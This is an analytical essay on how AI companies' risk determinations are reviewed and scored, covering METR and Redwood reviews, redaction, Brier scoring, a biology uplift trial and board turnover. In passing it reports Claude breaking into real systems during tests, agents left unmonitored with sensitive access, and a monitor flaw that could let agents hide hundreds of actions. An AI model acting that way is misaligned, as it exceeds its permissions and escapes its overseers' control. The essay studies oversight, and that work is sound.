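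The company acknowledges as limitations that the models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. It also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These admissions are useful because each relates to a particular claim.

Anthropic also published Claude's review of the misalignment argument. A model can check a long argument for gaps with little effort, but its judgment of whether models like itself can be trusted is unreliable. A misaligned model would have reason to approve the argument, so Claude's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

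The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage led on Anthropic's rating for catastrophic misalignment risk, which rose from "very low" in February to "low". The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious. The filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, until April 2026. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders could not have discovered either fact by testing the released models. The gap in the filters was still open when Anthropic published its February report, so readers who trusted the company's safeguards then were missing an important fact.

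### The terms of an outside review

The value of an outside review depends largely on what the company lets the reviewer see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under restrictive terms. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR reported that its conclusions had not changed during the company's check. The possibility of a veto can still lead a reviewer to soften a sentence in advance, though this review was blunt.

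Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic may cut only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe the cuts and say whether it finds them justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had asked for clear rules on this kind of contact.

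METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR, but they too may publish without approval. In the lowest tier, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Some control is reasonable because details of biological tests could help attackers, but Anthropic could remove those details without having the power to block SecureBio's conclusions.

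In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

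In November, OpenAI announced longer arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo looks for deception and sabotage and had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside models.

| Review in 2026 | What reviewers could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or cut anything |
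| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research, November | The private risk report, internal data and interviews | Anthropic could cut any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | No veto; cuts only in narrow categories |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary; OpenAI could cut sensitive information |
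| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Material within an agreed scope | Independent publication; OpenAI can cut confidential information and request delays |

METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a problem from one part of the company to another, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to stop where that scope ends. OpenAI's arrangement uses four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to all miss the same problem. The right to request delays under that arrangement matters most just before a release, because a warning published afterwards cannot affect the decision.

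At both companies, management picks the reviewers, except in the narrow cases where Anthropic's trust must approve them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for evaluations, but accepts free use of the companies' models, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

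Gyges is right that METR cannot stop a release, and an auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. But the ties have not prevented METR from publishing conclusions that embarrassed its host. Outside scrutiny can also help before the reviewer writes anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

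### Agreement for different reasons

METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. Unlike Anthropic, METR attributed the low risk mostly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

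When a company and a reviewer reach the same risk estimate for different reasons, readers can use those reasons to judge how long the agreement is likely to last. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model that is capable of causing one and gets past the safeguards. Using invented numbers, a company might put the chance of misalignment at 2%, the chance that such a model is capable enough at 50% and the chance that the safeguards fail at 50%, for a risk of 0.5%. A reviewer who agrees about the safeguards but puts misalignment at 20% and capability at 5% also gets 0.5%. If the next model is capable enough that both put capability at 50%, the company's estimate stays at 0.5% and the reviewer's rises to 5%.

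A headline saying that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would therefore mislead anyone deciding how to treat the next model. If METR is right, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic will need better evidence about alignment or safeguards even if nothing goes wrong.

METR had similarly accepted the February report's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it. The staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded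 it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Considering this evidence was fair to Anthropic, but much of it did not exist when the company made its determination.

### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than the factor of two at which its threshold for automated research applies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

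The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, and in the private version Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers couldn't tell from the public wording that the company was so close to the threshold, or that it might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

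The same day, METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, METR had interviewed researchers and examined internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

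The benchmark scores alone had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, a figure it described as subjective. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if researchers set up experiments 12 times as fast, they still have to wait for the computers to run them.

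Readers cannot check most of this. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For example, METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, which is what someone forecasting the next year would most want to read.

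### What should stay secret

Some secrecy is easy to justify. Publishing instructions for getting past a biological-weapons filter does immediate harm, and few readers need them to judge whether the filter works.

The commercial argument for redaction is harder to assess. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and so one of the two people who make its determinations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they covered what was driving the speed-up, which was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Helping other developers go faster is a real safety concern, but avoiding it requires the same cuts as protecting Anthropic's commercial interest,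 so outsiders can't tell which reason decided a doubtful case.

This defence is much stronger for withholding methods than for withholding conclusions, because a rival would learn a lot from an explanation of how Claude speeds up training but very little from the admission that the speedup factor might be above two. Anthropic's private wording revealed no technique when it became public in November, and Anthropic could have published the same words in August. Both here and with the withheld monitoring examples, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Two cases don't establish a habit, but they are a reason to let reviewers compare the versions every time.

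Companies could also argue that staff write more honestly when they expect no outside readers. The Federal Reserve's transcripts give this some support, because members asked fewer questions once they expected publication. But a risk report is a prepared document, and publicity seems to do little harm to prepared arguments. A company can publish its conclusions and still keep its discussions and early drafts private. Now that outsiders read the internal version of the report, staff may start to write it as guardedly as the public one. METR's access to ordinary working tools and conversations may therefore prove more valuable than its access to the finished report.

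Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Developers need to know in detail how others train and monitor their models before they can agree on common standards. They learn this mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is difficult. Scientists outside the industry have different incentives and could contribute if they had the facts. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it was careful or overly friendly. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing evidence.

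The last of these arguments applies to METR itself. Its November assessment may be excellent, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking. A redaction statement helps a little, because readers then at least know where the gaps are. METR included one in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it.

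Delay can make even a complete disclosure less useful. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the section on automated research came out 16 weeks after that date. By then, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training two more models.

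## How to tell whether determinations were right

METR corrected one of Anthropic's August statements by reading the private figures behind it. Readers can check a determination against later events only if it contains a claim that those events could contradict, and most published findings contain none.

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded for Anthropic that misaligned actions by its deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe. The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In thezvi's summary, the company's separate claims still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Outsiders can't tell whether the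 new rating means the risk is twice as high as before or fifty times as high. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### Writing a finding as a forecast

Outsiders can score a determination if it states a probability, a date and a test that will show whether it was right. The table shows two of Anthropic's findings rewritten in this form. The tests and numbers are illustrations, since the company published neither.

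| Published finding | The finding as a forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research | "There is a 3% chance that by 10 May 2026 Opus 4.6 will complete, without help, at least eight of ten projects meant for new research staff. Three outside graders, who do not know who did the work, will decide whether each result is good enough." |
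| October 2025: the risk from misaligned actions by deployed models is very low | "There is a 2% chance that by 28 October 2026 the company or an outside reviewer will confirm that one of these models deliberately sabotaged safety research. There is a 0.01% chance that such sabotage will contribute to more than 1,000 deaths by 2030." |

The second finding needs two statements. The one about deaths matters most, but people will probably never learn much from it, so the finding also needs one about sabotage, which could plausibly come out either way within a year. To write the test, the company must also settle questions that its prose leaves open. For example, Anthropic found cases of Claude breaking into real systems during tests, and a good statement would specify beforehand whether such a case counts. Someone other than the board should judge the outcome, since a board will be tempted to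 read a borderline case in its own favour.

A board that clears a model has already judged the danger to be below some limit. Writing the number down only makes that judgement visible, though companies may object that such numbers are falsely precise. They have a better objection on legal grounds, because a company that wrote "2%" before an accident would have produced evidence for the victims' lawyers. It could reduce this problem by leaving the numbers with an outside evaluator, who would publish the scores later, although a court might still obtain the numbers.

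### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a board gives an event a 5% chance, it scores 0.05², or 0.0025, if the event doesn't happen and 0.95², or about 0.90, if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a member believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*. Her expected score is

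*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the last term, so she does best by stating what she believes.

Suppose that over two years a board makes 20 forecasts that outsiders will find a way round a particular safeguard within six months.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

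The squared gaps add up to 1.7 for the first group and 2.5 for the second, so the board's score is 4.2 / 20, or 0.21. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

- **Calibration error** is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates. Both groups are off by 10 percentage points, which gives 0.01. The board was too confident in both directions, and it could correct this simply by moving its numbers towards the middle.
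- **Resolution** measures how well the board separated the safeguards that failed from those that held. The actual rates of 20% and 60% each lie 20 points from the overall rate of 40%, which gives 0.04. To improve this figure the board needs better evidence or better judges.
- **Base uncertainty** depends only on how often the event happens. With an overall rate of 40% it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and the board can do nothing about it.

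The three parts give 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. If the board had forecast 40% every time, its calibration would have been perfect and its score 0.24, but nobody could have used its forecasts to decide which safeguard to repair. Base uncertainty makes it unfair to compare the raw scores of two boards that faced different questions.

The Brier score distinguishes poorly between very small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes. By the formula above, stating 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds 0.00008 to the expected score, less than stating 51% when the truth is 50%. Yet at the cost ratio of 99 used earlier, the first mistake could lead a board to release a dangerous model. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates such forecasts better. If the event happens, a board that said 0.1% scores 6.9 and one that said 1% scores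 4.6, while their Brier scores are almost the same (0.998 and 0.980).

### Catastrophes are rare

No scoring rule helps much if the event almost never happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If one board believes the lower figure and another the higher, a decade without such an epidemic would hardly help us choose between them, because it has a 97% chance if the first board is right and an 86% chance if the second is. It would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

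A board can forecast indicators that would come before a catastrophe, such as test results or the discovery of a serious hole in a safeguard, but it also needs to state in advance what each result would imply. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The participants predicted how far AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical test results. When real results arrive, everyone can see whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would. The link between an indicator and a catastrophe is still a matter of judgement.

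Incident counts are another way to check a determination, but they depend on what people look for. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved the company's strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, or users who got past them may also have escaped notice. The report presents selected notable cases, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. Public databases can make a company that discloses more appear to have more incidents. For example, one entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of a risk report. A useful count needs a fixed definition of an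 incident, the number of conversations searched, and an estimate of how many cases the search would miss.

### Safeguards change the outcome

If a board warns of harm, the company adds safeguards and nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked. The board can partly address this by making two forecasts, one with the safeguards and one without. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did so. Their median estimate of the annual epidemic risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

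Only one of those two futures can happen, so we can never score both forecasts from events alone. Researchers can come closer by giving people a model without its safeguards, under supervision, and measuring how much it helps them. Inspection can also show, before anyone is hurt, that a finding about safeguards was wrong. For example, Anthropic discovered the 11-month gap in its biological filters, which contradicted any earlier assumption that they covered all traffic. A board could have stated that assumption as a dated forecast, such as "An audit in April will find the filters running on at least 99.9% of conversations."

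### A withheld model leaves no record

The public may find out if a company releases a dangerous model, but if it holds back a safe one, nobody sees the harmless use that would have followed. A board could therefore be far too cautious for years without any visible error. This makes it hard to tell whether it was right to hold back OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra or Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release.

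Internal use of a withheld model leaves some record that outside evaluators can study. The company can also run a controlled trial with the model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an inexpensive trial, run before launch, in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Reflection's own model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, but its design would work equally well for a withheld model, and it measures whether a model would add to the danger from those already available.

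An independent panel provides a different kind of check. If several outside experts see the evidence on a withheld model and nearly all put the danger at 0.1% while the company's board put it at 20%, the board should have to explain the gap. The panel can also be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't settle who was right, but it does draw attention to a decision that would otherwise go unexamined. AI forecasters might provide a cheap second panel. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes them as approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of users of the website Metaculus by May 2026, although still far from that of its professional forecasters. An AI company would have to avoid using the model under review, or a close relative of it, as one of the forecasters.

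### What "cannot rule out" could mean

A board that says it "cannot rule out" a danger may think the danger has a 2% chance of being real or a 60% chance. The simplest remedy is for the company to publish the probability below which it considers a threshold ruled out. If that limit were 5%, each "cannot rule out" would mean "at least 5%", and a long run of such findings could be tested. If later experiments showed that none of 100 such models had crossed the threshold, the company would have been using the phrase too freely, because that result would have less than a 1% chance if the cases were independent and each model had at least a 5% chance of crossing. Individual companies will not make 100 such findings soon, so outsiders would have to pool several companies' records.

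### The biological precautions of 2025

Two companies took precautions in 2025 without establishing that they were needed, and a later experiment tested part of the risk that concerned them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined that the model needed them, but because of the model's better test results, it "could not rule out the need". In July, OpenAI treated a new agent as High capability in biology, although the *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI repeated the precaution for GPT-5 in nearly the same words.

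That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks of access to a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. These models included Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that stand in for making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

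Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with the early stages. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

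#### How much the trial should change a board's mind

The result is evidence against the fear, but it is weaker than it looks because so few people finished. Suppose a board had thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled a novice's odds of success and an 80% chance that it made no difference. If AI made no difference, each of the nine finishers was about equally likely to come from either group, and there was a 25% chance that exactly four would come from the AI group. If AI doubled the odds, each finisher had about a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was 10%. The result was 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference, so the board should have lowered its estimate of the chance that AI doubled the odds from 20% to about 9%. If it had instead feared, with the same 20% probability, that AI tripled the odds, it should have lowered that estimate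 to about 4%.

Even a 4% probability of danger is above the 1% limit, which followed from treating a missed danger as 99 times as bad as an unneeded precaution. The trial could therefore lower the estimated danger without making the precaution a mistake. Anthropic also wanted to develop and refine its protections before it needed them, and no such trial could refute that reason for acting early.

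The trial is only a partial test of the companies' forecast for other reasons too. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, it simplified some tasks, and no participant had to carry out the whole process. Four in ten of the AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells was an obvious thing to show the model. A determined attacker might learn to use the tools better. In a METR post (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that it addressed only novices' laboratory skills, and that a study of AI helping expert teams with new weapons would be much harder to run.

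AI also seems to help more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. A study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a gain of 2.53 times for Opus 4 in an earlier controlled trial. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which does not quite exclude a gain of 2.5. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that companies overrate hands-on knowledge as a barrier. The low success rates weaken that argument somewhat, since most novices failed even though they could use any written instructions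 on the internet. But novices succeeded at growing cells much more often than the researchers had expected, even though people usually learn that skill from a mentor.

The trial is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. METR's author proposes repeating such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but a shortage of people able to run it was a bigger constraint than money. Four frontier models came out while it was under way, so a trial can correct a company's decision only if the company can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it can't do with open weights. In November 2026 Reflection said its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

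### What forecasters expected from the trial

The researchers collected predictions before revealing the results, so the trial also tested forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
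| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a reasonable response to one trial of old models.

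They also gave numbers that someone can score later. In a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, they expected 7% of the AI group to succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. No published determination about a frontier model commits its authors this clearly to what they would conclude from a future result.

### How forecasters did on AI progress

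On what models can do in tests, forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict a wide range of global risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, the participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

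| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the four figures give a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The four misses are not independent, since one wrong belief about how fast AI would progress could produce them all. Even so, a company would be unwise to assume that general forecasting skill protects a board from underestimating its next model.

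Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend either. Before a board takes credit for a good forecast of test scores, it should therefore check what a straight line through the previous scores would have predicted.

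People's accuracy on these short-term questions did not correlate significantly with their views on the risk of human extinction. This limits the usefulness of nearer-term indicators. A board member who has an excellent record of forecasting next quarter's test results has earned trust in those forecasts, and perhaps a little trust in their forecasts of catastrophe.

A newer panel repeated the underestimate within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports members' predictions of the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measures length by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, while the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours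 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so more than four fifths of the growth that experts expected by December had already happened.

Forecasters have made both errors in biology. Most participants in the institute's earlier panel thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Forecasters then overestimated how much models of that generation would help novices in a laboratory. A board should be suspicious of reassuring forecasts about test scores, and about equally suspicious of the inference from a high score to a real weapon. It can learn which steps in its reasoning go wrong only if it forecasts each one separately.

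### Improving a group's forecasts

The best evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, and the researchers randomly assigned many of them to different methods.

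Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Among other things, the course taught people to start with how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. In the first year, teams whose members shared information and questioned one another were 23% more accurate than people working alone, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Ordinary teams beat the average of separate individuals' forecasts, a harder standard, by only about 10%.

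The researchers also put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters into elite teams. In later years, these teams were 15% to 30% more accurate than prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites work by Mellers and colleagues showing that such forecasters stayed accurate for several years, so their records reflected more than luck. To combine everyone's answers, the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that prediction markets beat a simple average of forecasts, but that team forecasts adjusted in these ways beat the markets. Using all its methods, the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

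A common formula for moving an average *p* outwards is

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The justification is that each person holds only part of the evidence. If five people start from even odds and each reaches 70% on completely separate evidence, together they have grounds for about 99%. If all five have read the same report, they have grounds for 70% and no more. Members of a company's review board are closer to the second case, so the company should adjust their average little or not at all.

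Weighting forecasts by each member's record is also harder for a board. The volunteers answered hundreds of questions, most of which had answers within months, while a board may make only a few determinations a year. It could build a record faster by having every member forecast the results of each test before staff run it, which takes a few minutes per test. Within a year or two, the board might know which members are good at predicting biology results and which are good at predicting attacks on safeguards, if the same people stay on it.

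### Public bodies that grade themselves

Some public institutions already publish their errors. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the economy and the government's finances, has reviewed its own past forecasts in a regular report since 2011.

The Bank of England came under pressure after it failed to foresee the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Ben Bernanke's April 2024 review found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. Without that comparison, the Bank might have blamed its own methods for a shock that other forecasters also missed. Bernanke recommended that staff identify large errors and their sources, and regularly discuss with policymakers whether faulty models or faulty judgements were responsible. The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

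Bernanke's review of the Bank of England's forecasting advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which showed how likely it considered various outcomes, and to rely more on scenarios. Bernanke thought the charts told the public little, but dropping them makes the Bank's forecasts harder to grade. Outsiders could compare the charts' probabilities with what happened, which they can't do with a scenario that has no probability attached.

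An AI company could publish a yearly table of its dated forecasts, their outcomes and the three parts of its Brier score, leaving out only the questions that would help an attacker. This would be especially useful for signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to account for past errors when they set safety margins. They have no good way to do that without such a record.

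## What happens when members leave

A company can learn which of its board members judge well only if they stay long enough to build a track record of judgments. When members leave, the board loses some of what they knew. Its average opinion can also shift even though nobody has changed their mind, and outsiders may mistake that shift for a response to new information about the model.

### An average that moves by itself

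Suppose that five members estimate the probability that a model is dangerous. Before the next determination, two of them leave and two newcomers join.

| Member | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 20% | Has left |
| E | 40% | Has left |
| F | Not yet a member | 5% |
| G | Not yet a member | 5% |
| Mean | 20% | 10% |

The board's estimate has halved, but A, B and C haven't changed theirs. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't help, because it also falls from 20% to 10%. If each member votes to hold back any model they put at 15% or more, the first board holds this one back by three votes to two, and the second clears it by four votes to one.

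For a board that stays the same size, the change splits into two parts:

change in mean = *s* × (change in the stayers' mean) + (1 − *s*) × (newcomers' mean − leavers' mean),

where *s* is the share of members who stayed. Here the first part is 0.6 × 0 and the second is 0.4 × (5 − 30), so the whole fall of 10 percentage points comes from composition.

The two parts can also move the mean in opposite directions. Suppose new tests had led A, B and C each to raise their estimate by 5 points. Readers would see the board's mean fall from 20% to 13%, although every member who had judged the model twice was now more worried. If D and E had stayed and also raised their estimates by 5 points, the mean would have risen to 25%.

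The split gives readers a reason to ask why the newcomers disagree with the people they replaced, rather than what the new tests found. It doesn't show who is right. E may have been an alarmist, and F and G may know something the others don't.

### Economic forecasters who come and go

Economists have run into this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen forecasters about the American economy. In February 2008 the bank announced that expected growth for the current quarter had dropped from 2.2% to 0.7% in three months. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, point out that 48 people had answered the earlier survey and 50 the later one, but only 42 had answered both. In the extreme case, the six who left were all optimists and the eight who joined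 were all pessimists, which could have lowered the forecast even if the other 42 had not changed their views.

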